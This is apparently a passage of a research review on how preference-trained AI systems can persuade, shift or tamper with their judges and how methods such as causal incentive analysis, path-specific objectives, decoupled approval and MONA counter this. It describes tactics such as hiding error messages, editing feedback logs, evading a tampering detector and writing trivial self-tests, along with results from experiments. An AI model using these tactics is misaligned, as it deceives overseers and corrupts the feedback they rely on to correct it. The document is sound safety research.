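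A judge forced to choose between two nearly equal answers can also choose inconsistently. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older OpenAI models often picked a winner between answers that they scored almost the same, and often reversed their choice when asked again. These random reversals slow learning, but unlike a consistent preference for one style, they don't teach the policy anything in particular.

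The order of the answers can also sway a judge that compares two of them, which cannot happen when it scores one answer alone. The strength of this bias varies widely between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined pairs of summaries on which swapping the order exposed a bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs and favoured whichever summary came second in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142, with a much weaker preference for the second summary.

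If the developer shuffles the answers, an order effect alone gives the policy little to exploit, because the policy does not control where its answer appears. A judge who always chose the second answer would give every answer a 50 per cent win rate. The incentive returns when the effect of some text depends on the answer's position. A warning about "the next answer" helps only when the answer containing it comes first, but a policy that always includes the warning gains in half its comparisons and may lose nothing in the rest. Asking for a verdict in both orders cancels out a simple preference for the second answer, but the warning still has its effect in one of the two orders.

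### Can the judge be wrong?

An obvious reply is that if the preference oracle defines which answer is better, then an answer that wins its verdicts is better, and persuading the oracle cannot be an error. *Preference learning made easy* comes close to this position when it calls win rate the "only grounded evaluation" in preference learning. That is reasonable as a claim about comparison data, which record only which answer won each comparison, but it is a much stronger claim, and harder to accept, when applied to what the homeowner needs.

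The answer to the objection is to separate the judge's actual verdict from the one the same judge would give if well informed. In the example, the homeowner favours M 60 per cent of the time, but would favour it 10 per cent of the time if well informed. The standard for calling M a mistake is still the homeowner's own preference, applied to the facts, so no outside authority on boilers is needed. The gap between the two verdicts differs from the one that Formenti and colleagues study, between a person's preference and a model's imperfect copy of it, because even a perfect copy of the homeowner would choose M.

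Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this distinction into mathematics. Their human judge sees only part of what an agent did, forms a belief about the rest and compares how good the two runs seem. Leaving out a constant for how consistently the human chooses, the verdict is

P(o ≻ o') = σ(Ĝ(o) − Ĝ(o')),

where o and o' are what the human observes of each run, and Ĝ is the value the human expects given that observation.

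One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −3 and an untouched system is worth 0. A user who sees an error knows that the value is −3. A user who sees no error in the log thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the assistant left the system alone, and so expects a value of −0.6. The user therefore prefers a failed installation with a hidden error to one with a visible error 92 per cent of the time. A user who knew about both failures would have no preference.

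Lang and colleagues call the resulting behaviour deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy makes its performance look better than it is. They also identify overjustification, in which a policy sacrifices real value to make a good impression. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that standard RLHF treats as optimal is either truly optimal or shows at least one of these faults. Both faults depend on the human not seeing everything. If the human does see everything, and the same assumptions about how people choose hold, comparisons reveal the true value of every run up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy.

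Their theorem concerns training on an inferred score, but the mechanism also works without one. The verdicts above follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with apparent value in place of the hidden score. The result in *Preference learning made easy* then implies that a policy that simply maximises its win rate will also pick whatever looks best, if it can choose freely among outputs.

The informed verdict is an imperfect standard because nobody observes it directly and someone must decide how much information is enough. For a new boiler, that could be an afternoon with the figures, an engineer's report, or a year of using it. Information can also change what a person wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then changes her mind and asks for some. More facts about nutrition may not settle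 which request should count. The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change, and finds that each one either risks rewarding unwanted influence or makes the system so cautious that in many settings it does nothing.

For many disputes about persuasion, the standard can be much less ambitious and only has to identify facts that would clearly change the verdict, such as a failed installation or an invented saving. If the homeowner would still prefer a warmer tone after learning everything relevant, the warmer tone makes the answer better for them. A clear explanation may also win more verdicts because it brings the judge closer to an informed view, and there is no reason to discourage that.

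*Institutional AI* goes further and argues that the preference framework offers no way to tell genuine alignment from learned deception. That is true of a single set of verdicts from a judge who has been fooled. But a developer can give a sample of the same pairs to people with more time, better tools or access to the full logs, and compare their choices with the original choices. In the boiler example, this check would expose the policy well before M took over. It would miss any deception that the second group failed to notice.

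## The view that causal structure decides, whatever the form of feedback

A homeowner misled by a draft might give it eight out of ten or pick it over another draft. Either way, the draft affects the homeowner's judgement, and the judgement affects training. Some researchers conclude that this causal chain matters more than whether the judge gives scores or comparisons. On their view, training can favour influencing the judge whenever an output can change the judge and that change can improve the output's evaluation. To remove the incentive, a designer has to prevent outputs from changing the judge or prevent those changes from improving the outputs' evaluations.

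The view grew out of work on agents with numerical rewards, but the argument does not depend on numbers. In their study of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply the same analysis whether a system learns its reward from preferences between runs of behaviour, demonstrations or verbal instructions.

### A test for control incentives

The main tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantity it maximises (its utility), and circles for other relevant variables. An arrow from A to B means that A can directly affect B, unless B is a decision, in which case it means that the agent knows A when it decides.

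Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw such a diagram for a recommender system that maximises clicks. The posts it shows affect clicks in two ways:

posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

The recommender can gain by changing what its users think, because its posts affect their opinions and their opinions affect clicks. For example, if emotional users are easier to predict, posts that stir up strong emotions will bring in more clicks. *Agent Incentives* calls the incentive to change opinions an instrumental control incentive. It proves that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. The recommender has no such incentive on the opinions a user held beforehand, even though they also affect clicks, because no arrow leads to them from the posts.

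The formal definition separates a decision's effect on one variable from its other effects. Suppose the household assistant chats with the homeowner all winter, and in spring the homeowner compares its advice on the boiler with a rival's. The assistant's advice wins 65 per cent of the time if its remarks have been neutral, and 80 per cent if it has disparaged cautious advisers. If it had made the disparaging remarks but the homeowner's tastes had stayed as neutral remarks would have left them, its advice would win only 60 per cent of the time, because the remarks are mildly annoying. The change in the homeowner's tastes therefore accounts for the 20 percentage points between 60 and 80.

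In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

Here U is the utility, pa is what the agent knows when it decides, and U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while the actual decision kept all its other effects. In the example, X is the homeowner's tastes and d is the decision to make neutral remarks. Disparagement is the optimal choice, and the two sides are 0.60 and 0.80.

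*Agent Incentives* also shows how to remove the recommender's incentive to manipulate the user. The designer trains a separate model of the user's preferences and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. Changing the user's real opinions then brings no extra reward. However, the model has to predict what the user would click on with their original opinions. If its training data came from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its predictions would reflect those changes.

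A diagram without a path rules the incentive out, but a path only makes it possible, because an arrow means that one thing can affect another. The diagram also can't show which of two incentives is stronger. Someone has to know where the arrows go, and that is easier to work out for a reward computed by the designer's own code than for a homeowner's tastes.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intentions from control incentives. An intention concerns the reasons an agent had for choosing its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. The same graphical test applies to both.

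### Tampering with the function, the feedback or the input

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to their rocks-and-diamonds agent, which pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area. Two switches determine whether rocks and diamonds in that area earn +1 or −1 each, and the agent can flip a switch by standing on it. The switches start out wrong, so rocks earn +1 and diamonds earn −1. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the switches.

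An agent that maximises its reward tampers with the reward function by setting both switches to +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds. Walking around the user to avoid a correction is tampering with the feedback. In another version, the agent can tamper with the input by sticking pictures of diamonds to its camera, so that the intact reward function counts diamonds that don't exist.

All three have counterparts when a judge compares answers. An assistant could overwrite the stored judge model, interfere with the comparisons that people use to retrain it, or hide an error message so that the judge sees a clean installation. The last is persuasion, as this report uses the term.

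Everitt and colleagues' simplest remedy for agents that plan ahead is to have the agent score every imagined future with its current reward function, even if the function would have changed by then. Flipping a switch then gains the agent nothing. But the function may still change later, and the agent's behavior depends on whether it plans for that. If it does, it has an incentive to protect its current function, so in the example it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. If it plans as though its current function would guide all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

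That result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it assesses the state of the world rather than its own later settings. The first assumption could fail if other people can inspect the function, since an agent might then gain their cooperation by changing it. For a system trained on preferences, the nearest equivalent of this remedy is to judge a whole winter of conversation by the tastes the homeowner had in the autumn.

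Another remedy is to treat what the user wants as a fixed but unknown fact, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. An agent that has tampered with a click then learns nothing from it. But nobody observes what the user really wants, so the designer has to specify how feedback depends on it. Designers usually assume, as in the Bradley–Terry model, that people choose better options more often, with some random error. This assumption does not describe the choices of someone the agent has manipulated, so an agent that relies on it will treat those choices as ordinary evidence of what the user wants.

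Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that pursues the reward function the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed some harmless fixed policy. This approach doesn't require specifying how feedback depends on what the user wants, but the agent has to predict how the user would have responded. It can learn to do this only if people's responses follow the same stable pattern in the real and imagined cases. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case. Both approaches leave an incentive to gather information about the user, which a capable agent might do by forceful interrogation.

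Input tampering needs a different remedy, and one proposal is to calculate the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent that knows it has taped a picture to its camera doesn't believe there is a diamond in front of it, so it gets no reward for the picture. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. To apply the same approach, a judge would need access to what the assistant knows about the failed installation, which an edited log does not provide.

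Everitt and colleagues state that these designs prevent tampering but leave open the problem of specifying a good reward. If the homeowner likes confident answers, a judge perfectly protected from tampering will still reward false confidence.

### The diagram for a comparing judge

For a preference oracle, the basic diagram has few nodes:

output → verdict → recorded verdict

judge's state → verdict

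The judge's state covers a person's beliefs and tastes, or a model's parameters. Training maximises the recorded verdict. In the causal diagram, an arrow from the output to the judge's state would make judge shifting possible, and one from the output directly to the record would allow signal tampering.

All of these arrows remain if the judge scores an answer instead of choosing between answers. A comparison adds the rival answer as another cause of the verdict but removes no arrows. This is the core of the argument that the form of feedback does not determine whether an AI system has an incentive to manipulate or tamper with the judge.

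There is good evidence that a human judge's state affects the verdict. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which priming people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. For example, a person may favour a short, risky route for a robot they expect to perform perfectly, but a safer route if they expect it to make mistakes.

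In a causal diagram, persuasion is part of the arrow from output to verdict. For a learned reward model, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the response's surface features, such as its length, between the two. The paper proposes using an instrumental variable, which is something that affects ratings only by changing the quality of responses. A developer who had one could estimate how much quality alone contributes to ratings. It is hard to think of one for household advice, where almost anything that improves an answer also changes how it reads.

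A designer cannot delete the causal arrow from output to verdict, because the judge's choices would then carry no information about the answers. Training arrangements differ instead in the judge's state.

| Arrangement | Path through the judge's state | Routes that remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge, single answers | None | Persuasion |
| Conversation, judged at the end by the person in it | Early remark → judge's state → final verdict | Persuasion and judge shifting |
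| Retrained judge, each answer credited only with its own verdict | Output → new data → next judge, but no credit for later verdicts | Persuasion, with judge shifting as a possible side effect |
| Retrained judge, answers credited with later verdicts too | Output → new data → next judge → later verdict | Persuasion and judge shifting |

Signal tampering is possible in all four if the system can reach the record, and in none of them if it cannot.

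A more gullible judge would help the policy, but if the judge is a frozen model, none of the policy's outputs can make it more gullible. The diagram therefore contains no control incentive on the judge's state, although the policy could still persuade the judge.

Having a frozen model judge the transcript of a long conversation afterwards removes only part of the assistant's incentive to shift the person's views. The transcript includes the person's replies, so the assistant's remarks can still affect the verdict by changing how the person responds. For example, an assistant that has won the person over may receive warm thanks that lead the model to a more favorable verdict.

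If the judge is retrained, the incentive to manipulate it depends on whether training credits an answer for its effect on later verdicts. Even without such credit, the judge may drift towards favouring the policy's habits, and later training can reinforce answers that benefit from this drift.

The diagram can't settle whether comparisons weaken the incentive, because most of the reasons for thinking they do concern how strong the influence along an arrow is. A constant added to both scores cancels out, and extra flattery gains little once an answer nearly always wins, but the arrows are present in both cases. The causal argument shows that switching to comparisons cannot by itself remove a route to manipulation or tampering, but not that the incentive along each route stays equally strong.

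### Choosing whom to ask

The diagrams above treat the judge's state as either open to influence or closed to it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a case in between, which they find by studying an agent that learns its reward function while already trying to maximize it.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and then adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier, so it is worth 10 to a child who adopts it as a goal, while medicine is worth 1 to a child who adopts that instead. Whether the child has an incentive to manipulate the answer depends on what the parents would say.

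| What the parents would say | What the child's choice of parent affects | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, independently | The answer whenever they disagree, but not its probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father "doctor" | The answer itself | Riggable |

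Learning is unriggable if the agent's expected goal is the same whatever policy it follows. In the middle row the child has a 50 per cent chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so no choice of parent tilts the odds. Uninfluenceable learning has to satisfy a stronger condition. There must be a fixed rule that links each possible world μ to probabilities for each goal R, so that what the agent has seen, h, matters only as evidence about which world it is in:

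P(R | h) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The middle row fails this condition. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the rule would have to give a definite goal, but the child's goal depends on which parent it asks.

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show why the weaker condition isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to win with the side it gets. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it scores when the other side wins. With or without the swap, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being scored on a white win and a 50 per cent chance of being scored on a black win, so the learning is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is far easier than winning.

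With riggable learning, an agent may even accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the parents disagree, as in the last row, and asking the mother deducts 1 point whichever goal the child adopts. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields only 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid version of the problem, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a penalty of 0.1 per step. They took the mother's answer as the correct one. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent learned to ask neither. It went to the money with its goal still undecided and scored 4.9 by its own measure, which is half the value of the money minus the penalty for one step. By the correct standard it scored −0.1. A second agent, which pursued the goal the mother would have named if asked, went straight to the stethoscope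 and scored 0.9.

When the parents answered independently, the ordinary agent asked the father because he stood nearer. It expected 5.2 points but actually earned 2.45, since the parents disagreed half the time. The agent that deferred to the mother walked further and earned 5.0.

None of this requires the parents to give scores, since "banker" or "doctor" is already a choice between two options. A household assistant's learning would be riggable in the same way if the assistant could decide which member of the family compared its drafts and knew that one of them always liked the expensive boiler. The developer can avoid the problem by freezing the judge in advance, but then can't correct the judge's mistakes during learning. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, including one they modify to fix its mistakes.

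### Ignoring gains through a protected variable

Designers sometimes cannot prevent an agent from affecting the judge. A household assistant that talks to someone all winter will change their views in some way. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, therefore leave the environment as it is and change the agent's objective. They call a part of the world delicate if deliberately interfering with it could easily do harm and nobody can specify a good reward for it. Their main example is a person's political beliefs. The agent maximises its usual utility, excluding any part that comes through its effect on the delicate part of the world.

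To calculate this, the designer picks a default action ā and evaluates each candidate action a as if the delicate variable Z had taken the value it would have had under ā:

score(a) = U(a, Z_ā).

In the winter conversations, Z is the homeowner's tastes and ā is making neutral remarks. Disparaging cautious advisers now scores 60 per cent instead of 80, because the 20 points that came through the homeowner's tastes no longer count. Neutral remarks score 65 per cent, so they are now the better choice. The calculation is the same whether the homeowner gives scores or compares drafts.

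Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and a short cut earns 10, but a person is standing in the short cut, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short cut. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person were still blocking the short cut, so it takes the long way. If the person has already fallen in by accident, the agent takes the short cut, because it can respond to changes in the protected variable even though it gains nothing by causing them.

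A simple penalty for pushing people would also work there. The method is meant for effects that no one can write a penalty for, such as a change in someone's taste in news.

Someone has to estimate how the protected variable would have behaved under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy the designers trust, using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or holding it at its present value. Several earlier proposals are versions of this. Rewarding a recommender according to a frozen model of the user holds the user's preferences at their present value. Decoupled approval, which collects feedback on a different action from the one the agent carries out, uses a fresh sample from the agent's policy as the default.

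They tested all three estimates on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Each version slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random.

Removing an incentive therefore protects people only if the side effects that the system has no incentive to cause are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They think scoring software is plausibly stable, because an agent is unlikely to rewrite it by accident. But stability is hard to prove, and their simulated users were not stable.

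The calculation also depends on a case nobody can observe, that of a homeowner who has heard the disparaging remarks but has the tastes of one who hasn't. Beyond a single step, developers generally cannot work out the quantity that the method maximises from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or extra assumptions about how people change.

The designer must also choose what to protect. A clear explanation of a boiler's running costs persuades the homeowner by changing their beliefs. If the designer protected all of those beliefs, the assistant would get no credit for explaining anything, but it could still get credit for invented figures if only the homeowner's tastes were protected. Path-specific objectives are thus better suited to judge shifting than to persuasion, where honest and dishonest methods both work by changing what the judge believes.

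### When influence is part of the job

These remedies all need a version of the judge that the system has not influenced, whether frozen, predicted or imagined. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* raises the main objection, that an uninfluenced person may not be the right standard.

Its formal model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, to a Markov decision process, the usual description of an agent that takes actions a to move between states s and collect rewards. The cognitive state includes whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs and moods. Each action can change both the world and the person, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). For each θ, a reward function R_θ gives how the person would evaluate any action while in that cognitive state, including actions taken when they were in a different one.

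In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. In each state, Bob wants his current ratings to apply in the other state too, so no policy is best by both sets of ratings. If each step is scored by Bob's ratings at the time, two steps of exposure total zero and three total +100, so converting him is the best policy when there are three or more steps.

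A second example concerns Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant encourages him, he will become one and dislike it. The paper's eight definitions of alignment differ in whose evaluation counts, and five of them show the pattern:

| Whose evaluation counts | Comparable method | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Recommenders that maximise clicks over time | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
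| The person at the end | RLHF with comparisons made afterwards | Converts him, even in one step | Encourages him until the last step |
| The person at the start | A reward model fitted once and then kept | Leaves him alone | Encourages him throughout |
| The person as they would have been without the system | Path-specific objectives | Leaves him alone | Encourages him throughout |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may end up worse off than if the system did nothing | None | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

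The results for Derek count against the causal remedies. If everything is evaluated by his original ambition, the assistant gains nothing by changing his tastes, and the diagram shows no control incentive on them. Yet the best policy by that standard still changes them, because becoming a poet is what turns him against poetry. The causal definition counts this change as a side effect. The paper's broader definition says that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's evaluations develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition is closer to what training favours, and under it, protecting the judge's original tastes has not removed the incentive.

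A frozen judge can also entrench a bad starting point. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer fits the reward model, the best policy is to keep him that way. Refitting the model later may not help, since by then Bob will say he wants to stay as he is.

Requiring that no version of the person ends up worse off avoids all these results, but it often prevents the system from doing anything. In another of the paper's examples, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana off the sofa. She doesn't want the nudge when she is tired, but when she is energetic she is glad of it and wants more. The requirement rules out the nudge because it would leave the tired Diana worse off.

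The mathematical models of Diana's and Bob's cases have the same states, rewards and transitions. But most people would object to converting Bob, while many would approve of nudging Diana. So the model can't determine which influence is legitimate, and neither can a causal diagram, because it would have the same arrows in both cases.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts this and argues that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable". It aims to govern that influence responsibly without promising neutrality, since these systems will shape their users whatever designers do. That seems right for tutors and trainers, whose purpose is to change people. But someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable, and a company that profits from the homeowner's clicks is badly placed to do so.

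The objection is strongest against attempts to rule out judge shifting altogether, and much weaker against signal tampering. Whether the trainer should have nudged Diana depends on which of her preferences deserves more weight, but a log that the trainer has edited is wrong about what she chose, whichever of those preferences she acted on.

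## Training methods that separate an action from its own evaluation

If the household assistant can edit the log of the homeowner's verdicts, training can reinforce the edit, because the edit improves its own evaluation. A designer might prevent this by having the assistant carry out one action while the judge evaluates another. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) presents an algorithm based on this idea, for agents that can influence every channel through which people give them feedback.

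### Carrying out one action and judging another

At each step the agent is in a state s, and the algorithm sends the judge a query k, which is an action the agent might take. The judge answers δ(s, k). The algorithm receives a possibly corrupted version of that answer,

d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)),

where s′ is the state that follows the agent's real action. The corruption function c describes what happens to the answer on its way from the judge to the algorithm.

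The judge expresses approval, meaning how desirable it considers the action overall, including later consequences. Since the judge has already considered the future, the algorithm doesn't add up feedback from later steps. It favours the action with the highest approval now, which is called myopic optimisation. Approval only has to rank actions by the judge's preferences, so it is already close to a comparison.

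Ordinary approval training asks about the action the agent has just taken. If that action tampers with the feedback, the algorithm never receives an honest rating of it. One cure is to have a person rate each proposed action before the agent carries it out, but then the agent has to wait for the person at every step. Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait:

1. The policy draws an action a, and the agent carries it out.
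2. The policy independently draws a second action k, which goes to the judge.
3. The algorithm receives d̃, the possibly corrupted approval of k.
4. It adjusts the policy's parameters θ by α · d̃ · ∇log π(k | s), where α sets the size of the step.

High approval therefore makes k more likely and leaves a alone. With k = a, this would be the ordinary algorithm.

Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering has no average effect on these updates if it adds the same offset to every answer, so that d̃ = δ(s, k) + c(s′). The offset may depend on what the agent did but not on which action the judge is rating. The average update then splits in two:

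E[d̃ ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) ∇log π(k | s)].

The first term is the update that honest feedback would give. In the second, c(s′) depends on a, and ∇log π(k | s) depends on k. Because the policy draws a and k independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[c(s′)] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The second factor equals Σ over k of ∇π(k | s), which is zero. This is also why adding a constant to every score is harmless. Without decoupling, the offset and the gradient both depend on a, so their product doesn't split into separate factors, and the update favours actions that produce large offsets.

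Suppose the assistant can either advise the homeowner, which deserves an approval of 1, or edit the log, which deserves 0 but adds 3 to whatever the log records at that step.

| Action carried out | Action the judge rates | True approval | Recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Advise | 1 | 1 |
| Advise | Edit | 0 | 0 |
| Edit | Advise | 1 | 4 |
| Edit | Edit | 0 | 3 |

Ordinary training uses only the first and last rows, where editing gets an approval of 3 and advice gets 1, while decoupled training uses all four. Whichever action the assistant carries out, the recorded approval is then 1 higher for advice than for editing, as it should be. Single updates can still go wrong, since the last row reinforces editing, and a very large offset would make learning slow and noisy.

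This works even if the judge doesn't recognise the tampering. In the table, the edit earns a 0 because it is useless to the homeowner, whether or not the judge knows that it touches the log.

### Where the updates push and where they end

Uesato and colleagues distinguish update incentives, which are about the direction each training step pushes the policy, from convergence incentives, which are about where the policy ends up. Update incentives are aligned if the average update never lowers the true expected approval in any state. Convergence incentives are aligned if the policy settles on the actions with the highest true approval.

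Uesato and colleagues use the proof above, which concerns updates, to derive aligned update incentives for a simple policy that mixes two fixed strategies. They can guarantee that training reaches the right end point only when expected approval is a concave function of the parameters, a condition that neural networks don't meet. A concave function has no lower peaks where training could stop.

A second version of the algorithm uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Uesato and colleagues prove that this version converges if it corrects for how often it requests feedback on each action. Without the correction, it can converge on tampering even though the feedback is the same. A plausible reason is that the algorithm mostly updates an action's estimate while the policy favours that action, which for a tampering action is when the scores are inflated. An analysis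 of incentives therefore has to cover the learning algorithm as well as the feedback rule.

### The REALab experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. Two blocks form a register, and the distance between them encodes the feedback. An agent that pushes or throws a block changes the feedback it is trained on. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then stands on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

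| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent whose reward signal nothing could alter | 6% | 14.8 |

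The standard agent spent its episodes moving blocks and collected almost no apples. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The remaining 6 per cent looks accidental, since an agent walking around a room sometimes bumps into things. This is a small example of a side effect, and Farquhar and colleagues stress that path-specific objectives also leave side effects in place.

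Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling, when approval with myopic optimisation cut the rate from 78 to 18 per cent. The approval agents tampered when their route to the apples took them past a register, but they did not seek one out. Part of that improvement may be due to better feedback, because the approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards and gave the agent much more information at each step than the apples did. Comparing 18 with 6 per cent isolates the effect of decoupling, as does comparing 26 with 12 per cent for Q-learning. Dropping the correction from the Q-learning version raised its tampering rate from 12 to 19 per cent.

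The detector did worst. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples of tampering, penalised the agent according to the network's tampering score, and ended the episode when the score passed 50 per cent. On a standard agent it had not seen before, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. A developer would have seen the alarms become rarer. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining detectors with decoupling, or using them to decide whether to release a system.

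These results are now mainly of historical interest. The agents were small networks trained for about 100 million steps with simulated approval, and most figures are averages over two runs. *REALab* (2020), which introduces the platform, acknowledges that the platform offers few ways to tamper compared with the real world. The platform's registers are also separate from the task, whereas a real assistant constantly interacts with the user who provides its feedback.

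### Answers that raise their own ratings

The proof assumes that the offset is the same whatever the judge rates. Uesato and colleagues call this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback on queries about themselves.

Suppose the honest action H deserves an approval of 1 and the bad action M deserves 0, but carrying out M adds 3 to the recorded approval of M and nothing to that of H. If the policy carries out M with probability p, the average recorded approval is 3p for M and 1 for H. Training therefore favours H when p is below one third and M when p is above it, so decoupling still gives some protection while M is rare. Uesato and colleagues hope for a guarantee of this kind but leave the proof to later work.

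Decoupling stops protecting against tampering whose effects last. An assistant might install a rule in the logging software that marks every recommendation of a new boiler as the winner. Once the rule is in place, such recommendations are favored in every later query about them, whatever the assistant does in the meantime. So decoupling deals with signal tampering that affects all verdicts alike, but it can fail against tampering that targets particular answers.

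Persuasion doesn't need even one execution. The homeowner can't evaluate a draft without reading it, and a persuasive draft has its effect when the homeowner reads it. The bonus b therefore belongs to the query itself, so that d̃ = δ(s, k) + b(k), where δ now stands for the approval of a well-informed homeowner. The extra term in the average update is

E[b(k) ∇log π(k | s)] = ∇E[b(k)],

which is the direction that makes the policy's answers more persuasive on average. Independent sampling doesn't help, because a no longer appears in the formula. Rating a draft before sending it doesn't help either.

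The log accurately records what the homeowner thinks, so the channel is arguably not corrupted here. If so, the example instead violates another assumption that Uesato and colleagues make, that the judge's approval is accurate. The algebra stays the same. The homeowner's 60 per cent preference for the misleading boiler draft does not depend on whether the assistant sends that draft, the honest one or nothing.

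Judge shifting falls between these cases. If the assistant's remarks put the homeowner in a generous mood, all its drafts benefit equally and the effect cancels. But if the remarks make the homeowner prefer confident advice, only confident drafts benefit, and training can reinforce those drafts.

A model that grades its own work can raise its rating by simply giving itself higher grades. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. When the models' own grades determined their reward, the grades rose substantially without a matching gain in accuracy, especially in summarising, where quality is a matter of opinion. Removing the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, though the models could remain overconfident. This method is blunter than decoupling by independent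 sampling, because the self-assessment no longer affects the reward at all. Africa and Ting warn that even this may not be enough if a model understands its situation, because it might inflate its grades to influence whether its developers deploy it.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

An assistant can also influence its evaluation slowly, by taking an early step that leads to a better verdict later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, defined as an undesired strategy with at least two steps, all necessary for the high reward and none sufficient alone. The paper addresses it with a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

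Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise the total reward from then on:

r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(T).

An action at step 1 can therefore get credit for a reward at step 50. MONA chooses the action to maximise only

r_I(i) + r_A(i),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight. It has no reason to learn a plan whose first step looks pointless to the overseer, however well the plan would have worked.

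In causal diagram terms, the agent keeps a control incentive on the present state and its present rewards, but not on later ones. Farquhar and colleagues note that it also keeps an incentive to manipulate the approval, for example by making a human rater believe an action will turn out well.

Their first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, to write software in two steps. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another model rated whether each test was valid and correct. Then it wrote the program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a problem about removing repeated items from a list, it checked again and again that an empty list stays empty, and then submitted a program that always returns an empty list. MONA used the same ratings and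 rewards but gave the tests no credit for the program's later success. Its measured reward was lower, yet its programs did better on proper tests that the model had never seen. (The instructions told the model to be a "bad programmer", because it otherwise solved such problems too well to leave room for learning.)

The second experiment concerned loans. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan on the basis of the summary alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's finances predicted the "correct" decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most

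0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

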